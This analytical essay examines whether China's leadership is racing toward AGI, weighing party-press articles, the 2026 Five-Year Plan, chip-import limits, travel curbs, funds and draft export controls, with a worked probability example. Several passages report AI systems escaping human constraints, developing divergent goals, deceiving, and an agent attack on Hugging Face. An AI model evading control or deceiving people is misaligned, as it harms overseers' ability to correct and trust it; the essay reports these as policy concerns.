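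The Politburo had used the term AGI two years earlier, and Zheng Nanning, who lectured at this session, had his own theory of AGI. Xi could therefore have used the term. His apparent choice not to use it slightly supports Jamestown's critics, though leaders may also avoid terms that would alarm foreign governments.

Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who heads the party's Central Science and Technology Commission, was more direct in early 2025, when he said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's Believer dismisses this as diplomacy. Ding had reason to reassure foreigners, so his statement is weak evidence unless officials were saying the same thing to one another.

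### AI Plus and Jamestown's argument

By August 2025 the government was concentrating on adoption. That year's Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement of priorities, promised "the extensive application of large AI models" and mentioned AI-enabled phones and computers. The State Council then issued its AI Plus opinions, which set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

In the opinions, the State Council expected AI to bring about 生产力革命性跃迁, "a revolutionary leap in productive forces", and deep changes in the relations of production. In Marxist terms, productive forces are the tools and skills with which a society makes things, and relations of production are how it organises ownership and work. Transforming both would be something close to a second industrial revolution. But that revolution could come from spreading capable AI through every office and factory, as the first came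 from spreading steam engines and other machines.

The Jamestown Foundation argues that the opinions made AGI a national goal. The passages it quotes are about foundation models for science, "AI-native enterprises", intelligent devices and agents sold as a service. From the MIIT meeting two months earlier, it quotes an instruction to plan for 通用大模型 ("general large models") and concludes that AGI had been "written into the operating system of national industrial strategy". Neither set of quotations contains 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI. Jamestown itself uses terms such as "AGI-adjacent capabilities" and "applied AGI". If applied AGI includes the agents that companies were already selling in 2025, then Beijing wants AGI in the same sense as any government that wants its companies to use ChatGPT.

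Jamestown argues more convincingly that Chinese leaders need not choose between AGI and applications. In its account, adoption earns money and political support, frontier research gives China technology that foreigners cannot withhold, and each helps the other. This is plausible, and it weakens the Skeptic's argument, which treats every mention of hospitals or traffic as proof that nobody cares about AGI. But any evidence can be made to fit Jamestown's theory, whether an official mentions AGI or talks only about factories. Its claim that AGI is "a top-priority project" needs more specific support, such as a target for AGI itself or an order to put it ahead of other uses of AI.

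Kyle Chan of Brookings, by contrast, thinks that Chinese policymakers see AI as a tool. Di Dongsheng, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, makes a similar argument in *China's AI Strategy*. He describes AI Plus as a pragmatic path that puts specialised systems and quick returns ahead of speculative breakthroughs toward AGI. He compares China's open-source strategy to Mao's "encircling the cities from the countryside", because it first wins over foreign developers and poorer countries. Di therefore sees China as competing hard with the United States for users rather than for AGI.

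### The Five-Year Plan of March 2026

The Five-Year Plan is the best evidence that the central government uses 通用人工智能 to mean more than large models. In the translation Qian uses, the plan encourages innovation in multimodal, agentic and embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and calls on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The next sentence separately promotes 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models) and models for particular industries.

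Qian argues that these are separate tracks, and the plan's wording supports her. If both terms meant products such as chatbots, the planners would be proposing to explore a path to something they were already promoting in the next sentence. But the plan doesn't define AGI, so the term could still mean a versatile system that combines language, robots and cooperating agents without matching people at nearly everything.

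The planners want to promote large models but only to "explore" (探索) the path to AGI. Chinese officials tend to use this word for things they want people to try before the state commits itself. According to Qian, the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI. The plan's wording is close to that of Beijing's 2023 measures, so the aim may have moved into a national document from a city with many AI scientists. Qian finds other traces of the scientists' influence in the plan. Ya-Qin Zhang talked about agent swarms and collective intelligence in a 2025 speech on AGI, and in 2024 Zhou Bowen described the fusion of general and specialised models as a path to AGI.

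Qian warns against assuming that the state shares the scientists' aims when it uses their terms. She thinks officials who support embodied AI are probably thinking of China's low birth rate and shrinking workforce. Gong Ke, who heads an institute that studies China's AI strategy, told fellow Chinese that delivering AI to everyone matters more than the grand narrative of AGI.

The party press discussed these ideas more openly during 2026, but its writers disagreed. In January, *People's Daily* published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a conversation about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. Peng Fei, one of the paper's commentators, spoke with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads an AI safety institute. Peng opened by contrasting people's enthusiasm for 通用人工智能 (AGI) with the way they talk about superintelligence. This contrast makes most sense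 if AGI is a stage below superintelligence, as it is in American debates.

Yang Jianlei took the opposite view in June. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of expert articles in *Qiushi*'s sister magazine *Red Flag Manuscript*, he quoted the Five-Year Plan's passage on AI Plus and wrote that AI is neither "digital life" nor an all-powerful black box. He called it a new 生产工具, "tool of production", and said that people do not really want to build a separate mind. In his view, treating AI as a kind of being could lead to serious strategic mistakes. Although Yang rejected the idea behind AGI, he still wanted China to move from following to leading in basic research, and suggested that the state could support risky long-term projects.

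### Human control

Xi spoke at length about AI when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said that AI should always remain under human control. He objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which the *Wall Street Journal*, in an article republished by Mint, interpreted as a criticism of American chip controls. He also compared AI to a 千里马, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day, and said it should run fast and steadily.

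Two days later, the *Qiushi* website explained Xi's horse metaphor in *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026). The commentary associated speed with home-grown technology, strong industry and wider use, and gave robots on production lines as an example. It associated steadiness with preventing biased algorithms, misuse of data and a wider gap between rich and poor countries. It did not mention AGI or interpret the metaphor as a call to race toward human-level AI.

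A week after the speech, the website published a more worried article, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. In it, Zhong Yan reported Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that humans lose control of AI completely, along with the French AI scientist Yann LeCun's doubts. He also summarised Elon Musk's view that AI might escape human control once someone achieves 通用人工智能, which here must mean AGI in the strong sense, because general-purpose chatbots had existed for years. Zhong concluded that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, blamed weak American regulation for the incident, and said that China must not respond by refusing to develop AI.

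In September the cyberspace regulator updated its AI Safety Governance Framework. The 2025 version had warned that AI might one day compete with humanity for control. According to the *Journal*, the 2026 version described AI as increasingly able to act on people's behalf, interact with the physical world and deceive. AI systems already have these abilities to some degree, so the regulator seems to have added present dangers to the hypothetical ones. The framework shows what officials want companies to guard against, but not how likely the Politburo thinks these dangers are.

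Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his article on 13 September, the day before the update. He called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and, in the *Journal*'s paraphrase, the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. The dangers he listed were threats to party rule, critical infrastructure, data and the military, especially if foreign adversaries exploited AI. In her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke infers that Beijing is less afraid of rogue agents than of people using AI to tear society apart. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, describes China's race for AI as inseparable from the need to keep the party in control. A party with that fear might hesitate to build a system it could not control, but it might also fear an American system more.

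When President Trump began to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, China's Foreign Ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to his choice, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The reply was polite but careful, and did not commit China to the term or to any view of how soon superintelligence might arrive.

Xi's next notable remarks on AI came on 16 October, when he visited Ulanqab, home to one of the country's main clusters of data centres. He praised its progress but warned against disorderly expansion and "involution-style" competition, according to Ginger River Review. A week earlier, the Central Committee and State Council had called for a single national computing network. Xi may have wanted to save money by stopping cities from building unneeded data centres, or to concentrate resources for larger projects. He probably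 would not have given the warning if he wanted more computing power regardless of the consequences.

### *Qiushi*'s "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November, *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. The byline, Qing Yuan, has no job title or institution, which suggests a pen name. After discussing deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, the author writes that, even more alarmingly, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The author adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that this might even create major risks that "threaten human survival" (威胁人类生存).

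According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The translation matters less here because the surrounding sentence describes an AI that develops its own goals while its abilities grow rapidly, and then endangers humanity, which is the danger Western writers associate with an intelligence explosion. Earlier in the article, the author writes that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution.

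ChinaTalk's Believer argued in early 2025 that people who fear extinction from AI must believe in transformative AI. By that reasoning, the *Qiushi* article is the best sign so far that someone trusted to write for the party's main theory journal takes transformative AI seriously. It is much weaker evidence about the Politburo's views. The warning is a single sentence in a long article, and jacquesthibs notes that some may see it as the journal's opinion rather than a change in policy.

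Qing Yuan's recommendations also point away from a race. He or she wants international rules that include developing countries, complains that a few rich countries hold 87% of the world's large models, and criticises unilateral export controls and exclusive clubs. These recommendations also serve China's interests, since a danger to all of humanity is a good argument for giving China a larger role in global governance. Qing Yuan does not call for slower development, and fear of an intelligence explosion could persuade a government to try to reach AGI first, as it has persuaded some Americans.

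Three days after the article came out, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but jacquesthibs found that China's short record of the meeting added little detail.

Other party writers did not immediately repeat *Qiushi*'s warning. On 26 November Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to China's intelligence services, wrote on the front page of *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he complained that institutions were lagging behind technology and called for faster legislation on AI, data security and biotechnology. He worried about deepfakes, manipulation of public opinion and biased algorithms, and grouped AI with quantum computing and gene editing. He also wanted the state to use AI to detect threats to national security, which he expected to become a contest between algorithms.

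## Has the state acted as if it were in a race?

Since 2025 the Chinese government has promised AI companies enormous sums and stopped some of their leading engineers from travelling freely, as a country in a race might. But it has also kept out most of the American chips that the same companies wanted to buy, which makes little sense if AGI is only a few years away. These actions are better evidence of what the leadership wants than articles in the party press, because the government gives up money, chips or goodwill to take them. However, most also serve other purposes, and ordinary industrial policy explains many at least as well as an AGI race does.

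### Money for the whole industry

A government racing toward AGI would put most of its AI money into the few laboratories that might build it. The best-known Chinese pledge was instead to the AI industry as a whole. In January 2025 the Bank of China, a large state-owned bank, promised the industry 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years. Officials from the main economic and technology ministries attended the launch, as did Zhang Peng of Zhipu. The bank's chairman, Ge Haijiao, called large models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security". ChinaTalk's Believer takes all this as a sign of real commitment.

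The Bank of China's trillion yuan is less impressive in detail. The total includes loans, bonds, insurance and leasing as well as investment. It covers robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials along with chips, data and algorithms. It comes to 200 billion yuan a year, not much more than ByteDance alone first planned to spend in 2026. The bank has since pledged at least as much to biomedicine, also over five years, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Bank of China unveils 1 trillion yuan biomedicine support plan in Shanghai* (2026). The bank seems to announce a trillion yuan for important industries regardless of its views on AGI.

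In *Empowering Innovation through Technology Finance*, the Bank of China reports over 400 billion yuan in outstanding credit to more than 2,300 companies in the AI supply chain, an average of about $24 million each. Some of that may be older lending under a new label. A few very large loans could be raising the average, but the number of borrowers shows that the bank is lending across the industry.

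The state has spent more consistently on chips. Its semiconductor "Big Fund" started in 2014 and raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47.5 billion) in 2024. Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* connects the 2024 round with ChatGPT and the need for AI chips. The fund would make sense as part of a long race to AGI, which can't be built without chips, but China also needs chips for phones, cars and missiles, and it set up the fund eight years before ChatGPT.

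By comparison, the national AI fund is small. Two ministries created it in January 2025, days after the US tightened its chip controls, and gave it 60 billion yuan, about a sixth of the latest Big Fund round. It invests in young companies across the industry, especially those working on robots and self-driving cars. A 100-billion-yuan venture fund followed within a year, and its regional branches have backed companies in quantum computing and drugs as well as AI.

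These funds are part of a much larger group of government guidance funds, which use state money to steer investment toward industries that officials favour. Guidance funds have raised commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) over two decades. Nearly a quarter of the capital they invested between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related firms. In 2024, state-owned investors supplied 82% of the new money going into Chinese venture funds.

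Leia Wang's history suggests that the state was replacing lost private investment, which is a simpler explanation than that it was taking charge of AI. Foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018 and only about 20% in 2023, as relations with the United States worsened. Beijing's own crackdown on technology companies discouraged private investors at home. The state filled the gap with a method it had already used for solar panels and electric cars. Fund managers also tend to let local governments and private firms choose the companies, which spreads the money widely. Roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies have closed or deregistered in the past two years, which gives some idea of how many had joined the boom.

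Local governments help with computing power too. Beijing's city government gives companies at one technology park free computing worth tens of millions of dollars, according to a New York Times report summarised by the Greek site enikos.gr. This would help a start-up a great deal but cover only a small part of what a leading laboratory uses in a year. The city also pays companies that develop leading models, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Unveils 16 Measures to Boost AI-driven Industry Upgrades* (2025) singles out general-purpose agents that make factories more efficient. In January, Xinhua (2026) reported that the city wanted its core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan within two years. A laboratory could use the free computing to work on AGI, but the city judges its success by the size of the industry.

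### The search for a single project

A Chinese version of the Manhattan Project that the USCC wanted for the United States would give one programme first claim on China's best chips and researchers. The leadership knows how to run such a programme. Under Mao, "two bombs, one satellite" produced China's atomic bomb, hydrogen bomb and first satellite, and Xi still mentions it as an example. At the Beijing technology park in February 2026, he said China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, according to the same New York Times report.

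In early 2025 ChinaTalk found that Xi had not applied this idea to AGI. The Skeptic in that piece recalled an earlier "AI megaproject" that sounded like a crash programme but spread about $300 million across dozens of small research projects.

The nearest thing to a central programme since then is a plan to connect the country's data centres. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on linked computing hubs. State-owned companies such as China Mobile would run most of them, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips. The government had not confirmed the plan at the time, and the details might change (Avcioglu, 2026, *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push*). In October the Central Committee and State Council called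 for a single national computing network, which makes the core of Bloomberg's report more credible.

This is a kind of concentration, and the sum is large even by American standards. But the network would give many companies better access to computing, and its planned uses include healthcare, transport and city management. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) presents it as basic infrastructure.

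A network of this kind is also poorly suited to pre-training one very large model, because the chips have to stay synchronised. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre, but only microseconds to travel between chips in the same building. Data centres in distant provinces therefore can't easily work as one cluster, although they could divide up post-training work.

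A secret AGI project could exist, but it would be difficult to hide completely, because a site with 100,000 advanced chips needs well over 100 megawatts of power and would probably be visible on satellite images. Its purpose would be easier to hide. But companies that already complain about a chip shortage would notice if the state took a large share of the best chips. None of the accounts of their difficulties mentions this.

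### Turning away Nvidia's chips

The clearest test of Beijing's priorities came when Washington offered it more computing power. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s, worth roughly $54 billion at about $27,000 each, when Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock.

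In January 2026 China restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, whereas a government that expected AGI soon would have taken every chip it could get. Chinese customs told its agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy any unless necessary. TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026) reports that one source told Reuters the policy was "basically a ban for now".

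Officials also considered requiring anyone who bought H200s to buy a quota of Chinese chips, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*. Chinese chips could already run trained models for customers, but companies still depended on Nvidia's chips to train large models. The restriction therefore did the most damage to training, which matters most for AGI.

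The authorities gave no reason, and Reuters' sources didn't know whether Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers or gain leverage in talks with Washington. Trump's explanation, quoted in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, was that "they want to develop their own", and Brookings agrees. Chinese chipmakers now have 41% of the home market for AI chips, according to research firm IDC's figures in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

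Beijing later relented slightly. In July, *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies* (Hsiao, 2026) described a tentative plan to let a handful of the largest companies buy a small number of H200s. Analysts told the South China Morning Post that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" but still aimed at self-sufficiency (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 chips, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). The combined 20,000 is about 1% of the number Chinese companies had ordered.

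These limits are the best evidence that the state is not racing, because it had to choose between more computing power now and a stronger chip industry later, and it mostly chose the chip industry. A Believer could answer that Washington might cut off Nvidia's chips again at any time, so a country that wanted AGI would be foolish to depend on them. That is a good argument if AGI is ten years away, but if it is two or three years away, losing a year of training on H200s would matter far more than losing some of Huawei's sales. The limits are therefore strong evidence against the state believing that AGI is near, but much weaker evidence against it wanting to build AGI in the long term.

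The decision also hindered AI training less than it seems. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company could get up to 100,000 H200s under its American licence, and most of these had to stay outside mainland China. Companies could presumably still train models on them abroad, though Washington's November rule on remote access has made that harder. If Beijing responds by letting in many more Nvidia chips, assuming China can still buy them, it will have made training a higher priority.

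### People and companies

Governments guard their scientists when they think a technology could decide a contest between states. China has moved in that direction since March 2025, when it reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any trip abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* explains that China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies. The new curbs extended this practice to private firms and selected people by their importance to the country as well as by rank.

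In September the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes wider travel restrictions introduced the same month, including exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to the country's industrial or technological security. Bloomberg's account of the approvals relies on anonymous sources, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek responded to its questions, so the number of people affected is not publicly known.

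Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the restrictions were unsurprising, since American companies were offering some researchers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Any country might want to stop such recruitment, whatever it believed about AGI. The rules could also hurt China's chances in a race by discouraging researchers abroad from returning. Most Chinese-born researchers at American institutions already stay there, and Walsh joked that returning to China might now be a "one way" journey. A government in a hurry to build AGI might have tried harder to attract them.

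Beijing has also intervened in foreign takeovers. Meta agreed to pay about $2 billion for Manus, an AI agent company that started in China and moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities told Meta to unwind the purchase and reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country during the investigation. Manus built its agents mainly on other companies' models, so the sale would have transferred little of the knowledge a laboratory needs to train a frontier model. Officials seem to have been more worried that other Chinese start-ups would follow Manus abroad. In June they tightened the rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*.

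The evidence on state shareholdings is thinner. Leia Wang reports that state investors have led some of the largest financing rounds in Chinese AI, and ChinaTalk reports that Zhipu took money from several state-led funds in March 2025. Liang Wenfeng, however, told his investors that he expected nothing from the government. A state shareholder could push a laboratory toward AGI or toward software for factories, but neither Wang nor ChinaTalk describes one directing a laboratory's research.

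### Would Beijing stop open-weight releases?

Chinese companies give away models that American laboratories would sell. If Beijing thought these models were steps toward a decisive advantage, it would probably stop companies from releasing them. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed rules that would let the government do so by adding 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list, including the weights and source code of the most advanced models.

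It is not entirely clear which models the draft covers, because two accounts describe its criteria differently. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes models trained on "important data" that also have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. "Important data" means information whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) treats important data, size, ranking and training that uses 10^26 calculations as separate grounds for control. A huge model trained only on public web pages would therefore be covered under the second account but not the first. By a rough estimate, a company with 10,000 H200 chips would need most of a year to do 10^26 calculations.

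The draft also has large exceptions. It exempts open-source technology that is already public, and exports of open-source AI could qualify for automatic licences. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through websites and programming interfaces. The consultation ran until 15 November. Thorbecke concluded in a column on the draft, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, that Beijing was not restricting the flow of models for now but was showing that it could.

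The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on infrastructure and keep AI under human control. Its officials had other reasons as well. In June the Trump administration had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and some Chinese officials feared that the United States would use one of them, Mythos, to find weaknesses in Chinese software, according to Outlook India. The draft also restricts 12 solar and five biomedical technologies. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant, told The Straits Times that China had a growing lead in these industries. If the government is treating AI weights like solar-panel technology, it is probably protecting an industry more than guarding a route to AGI. A refusal to let Moonshot or DeepSeek publish a strong new model would be much better evidence of a race than the draft.

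### Licences and talks with Washington

Some state actions slow AI companies down. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to the public until regulators had finished their rules and granted it a licence months later. In early 2025, ChinaTalk's Skeptic joked that China was "speed-walking with a leash" and said that licensing still took several months for some companies.

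Licensing constrains companies less than it may seem to, because a licence controls what a company offers to the public and does not stop it from training a more powerful model or using one internally. It also hasn't prevented frequent launches, as the rush of new models before the Chinese New Year in 2026 showed. Licensing is fairly good evidence that Beijing puts control of information ahead of releasing chatbots quickly, but it has little bearing on AGI research. Regulators are still willing to investigate the leading laboratories. In September they were investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report that InternetUA cites.

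China has also talked to the United States about AI. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the White House did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

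Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead by at least a year and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said they should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither account mentions a limit on training or a way for the countries to inspect each other's laboratories.

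Beijing had a more immediate reason to keep the talks friendly, since Washington had restricted remote access to advanced chips three days earlier. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". Rivals can also talk while they race, as Washington and Moscow did when they set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles for decades. The talks are therefore weak evidence that China isn't racing.

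### The three conditions

The table sets each kind of action against the three conditions for racing: belief, priority and rivalry.

| State action | Is AGI near? | Does AGI come first? | Is it about beating a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank lending and state funds | No sign of this belief | No, the money goes to many industries | Partly |
| National computing network | No sign | No, it serves general users | Partly |
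| Limits on H200 imports | Suggests not | No, domestic chips come first | Yes, in chips |
| Travel limits and blocked takeovers | Possible | Unclear | Yes, in AI generally |
| Draft controls on model exports | Possible | Unclear | Yes, in AI generally |
| Licensing | No sign | No, control of information comes first | No |
| Talks with the United States | No sign | No | No |

None of these actions meets all three conditions. Beijing comes closest to meeting the third, because it is clearly competing with Washington over AI, though not necessarily for AGI. The travel limits and the draft export rules look most like racing, because they treat researchers and models as strategic assets and could drive away talent and foreign customers. But a government that expected AGI in 2060 could also reasonably adopt them.

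## When do enthusiasm and silence mislead about intent?

Most of what outsiders can observe about Chinese AI fits more than one explanation. A government might restrict its engineers' travel because it is racing toward AGI, or only because it wants to stop foreign companies from hiring them. An observation should change an analyst's estimate only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the other. People who forget this read too much into popular enthusiasm for AI, and sometimes into official silence about AGI.

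### A worked example

In an example with made-up numbers, an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that China's leadership is racing toward AGI. If there were 100 countries that looked the same to her, she would expect leaders to be racing in 20 of them.

She finds a very popular online forum with "AGI" in its name. Hobbyists and job-seekers might start one whatever their leaders believed, so she would expect to find such a forum in, say, 90% of countries with racing leaders and 90% of those without. That makes 18 countries with racing leaders and 72 without, so the share with racing leaders is still 20%.

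Next she learns that the government has taken the best chips away from companies and given them to a single project. She thinks racing leaders would do this half the time and other leaders only 5% of the time, so she would expect to see it in 10 of the 20 racing countries and 4 of the other 80. Her estimate that this country is racing therefore rises to 10 out of 14, or about 71%. It rises so far because such a project is ten times as likely in a racing country. If a quarter of the other governments also did this, perhaps to help their chip industries, her estimate would rise only to 33%.

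Suppose instead that she looks for a programme and finds none. That leaves 10 racing countries and 76 others, so her estimate falls to about 12%. But if governments kept half of all such programmes secret, she would find none in 15 of the racing countries and 78 of the others, and her estimate would fall only to about 16%.

| What the analyst observes | Chance of this if racing | Chance of this if not racing | Her estimate afterwards |
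|---|---|---|---|
| A popular "AGI" forum | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| A central programme | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| No programme, when none could stay hidden | 50% | 95% | 12% |
| No programme, when half would stay hidden | 75% | 97.5% | 16% |

Secrecy makes a lack of findings less informative, but doesn't make it evidence of a race. Even if governments hid every programme, her estimate would only return to 20%.

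The analyst's possible estimates, weighted by how likely each is, also have to average out to the 20% she started with. If no programme could stay hidden, she has a 14% chance of finding one and moving to 71%, and an 86% chance of finding none and moving to 12%. So if she would treat speeches about AGI as a sign of a race, she has to treat a lack of speeches as a sign against it, though perhaps a slight one. If she takes speeches as ambition and silence as concealment, neither can show her that she is wrong.

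### Signals, costs and competing hypotheses

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis separated signals, which an actor can send "on the cheap", from indices, which make poor bluffs because they demand too much of the actor or are too much a part of what it is. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* traces the idea partly to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who studied how people manage the impressions they make. A founder's promise of AGI is a signal, while the share of his chips that he gives to research would be closer to an index if outsiders could measure it.

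Leaders can also act deliberately to make their signals credible. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways to do this. Leaders can sink costs by spending heavily in advance, for example to mobilise troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that would hurt them at home if they broke it. Chinese leaders have tied their hands a little on adoption by setting dates for spreading AI through the economy, but they have set no date for AGI.

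But Fearon was writing about leaders who want other governments to believe them. A leadership that hoped to reach AGI in secret would avoid sending such signals, so their absence is weak evidence against a secret race. High spending doesn't prove an intent to build AGI either. ByteDance spends enormous sums, but a company that only wanted to run TikTok and a popular chatbot might spend much of the same money.

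Intelligence analysts also have to interpret evidence that fits more than one explanation. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for the CIA between 1978 and 1986. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* tells analysts to list all the reasonable explanations and the important evidence, then ask how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Heuer compares much evidence to a fever, which tells a doctor that someone is ill but not which illness they have. Analysts should then try to disprove explanations, because many facts support almost any reasonable theory.

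He illustrates this with invented evidence about whether Iraq would retaliate for the American bombing of its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statement that he would not retaliate, since Saddam might say this and retaliate anyway. More frequent or longer radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are some evidence of a planned attack, because Iraq would be more likely to make them if it were planning one. Many statements about AGI, whether from founders raising money or diplomats calming foreigners, are no better as evidence of intent than Saddam's.

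Dhami (2019) describes the technique as a defence against confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The paper gives the misjudgement of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of intelligence failure.

Heuer's technique is weak for a question like this one because it ranks explanations mainly by how much evidence contradicts them. In the worked example, a central computing programme wouldn't flatly contradict either explanation, yet it ought to move the estimate from 20% to 71%. Hardly any of the public evidence about China is impossible under either explanation, so analysts should probably write probabilities in place of pluses and minuses, an option Heuer suggests.

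### Buzzwords and silence

An analyst who assumes that people who use "AGI" as a buzzword believe in it will overestimate Chinese interest in AGI. Qian joked that if the AGI Bar were evidence of a race, the United States would have no chance of winning, since AGI had already spread to China's bars. The 8 million members claimed by the Way to AGI wiki are the same sort of evidence as the forum in the example.

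Political buzzwords can mislead too. The organisers of the AI Agent Olympics wrote that the rights to intelligence should belong to a 人类共同体 ("community of mankind"), which resembles the party slogan 人类命运共同体 ("a community of shared future for mankind"). The resemblance doesn't show that the party was behind the contest, because organisers of public events in China have good reason to borrow safe official language whether or not any official has taken an interest in them.

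The opposite mistake is to take silence for a lack of ambition. According to Qian, MiniMax and the Shanghai Innovation Institute were automating parts of AI development without mentioning recursive self-improvement, at a time when others in Chinese AI widely saw MiniMax as purely commercial. She thinks Western analysts are listening for words that Chinese researchers have no incentive to use. MiniMax is an odd example, though, because it was silent only about its method. By early 2025, its founder was publicly comparing the road to AGI to the Long March.

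She concludes that mentions of AGI or self-improvement in policy documents and company speeches don't show how determined China is. She is right that silence proves little, but her conclusion about mentions goes slightly too far, since people with an ambition are probably somewhat more likely to mention it than people without one.

### Translation

Because *tongyong rengong zhineng* is ambiguous, a plan for chatbots can look like a plan for human-level AI. Searching for a single Chinese translation can also miss relevant statements. Qian gives 递归自我改进 as the Chinese for "recursive self-improvement", but Zhipu's September announcement used 递归式自我改进, which adds one character and means nearly the same thing. An exact search for the first phrase would miss the second, as well as the Shanghai institute's 自进化闭环 ("self-evolving closed loop").

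An analyst who counted exact matches could report that Chinese laboratories had no interest in the idea, and later report a sudden surge when only the wording had changed. Examining what a laboratory did is slower but avoids most of this problem.

### Seeing one China, or seeing America

Pekingnology's *When “State Influence” Becomes a Shortcut* recounts a public argument between its author and Rush Doshi, a former White House official, over a story involving Tesla and how far one can infer the Chinese state's role from its influence. A friend in the United States advised the author not to have the discussion at all, because the distinction between state and society was imaginary. The author replied that China-watchers still have to do "the unglamorous work of attribution".

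The party could direct almost any Chinese company if it chose to, but the dispute over Nvidia's H200 chips shows why analysts need to distinguish companies' intentions from the government's. Chinese companies were trying to buy the chips while the government was keeping them out. An analyst who treated China as one actor would have to conclude that it both wanted the chips and refused them. Heuer warns that people tend to see central planning in foreign governments' actions, and to interpret inconsistent policies as cunning when they may come from bargaining between agencies.

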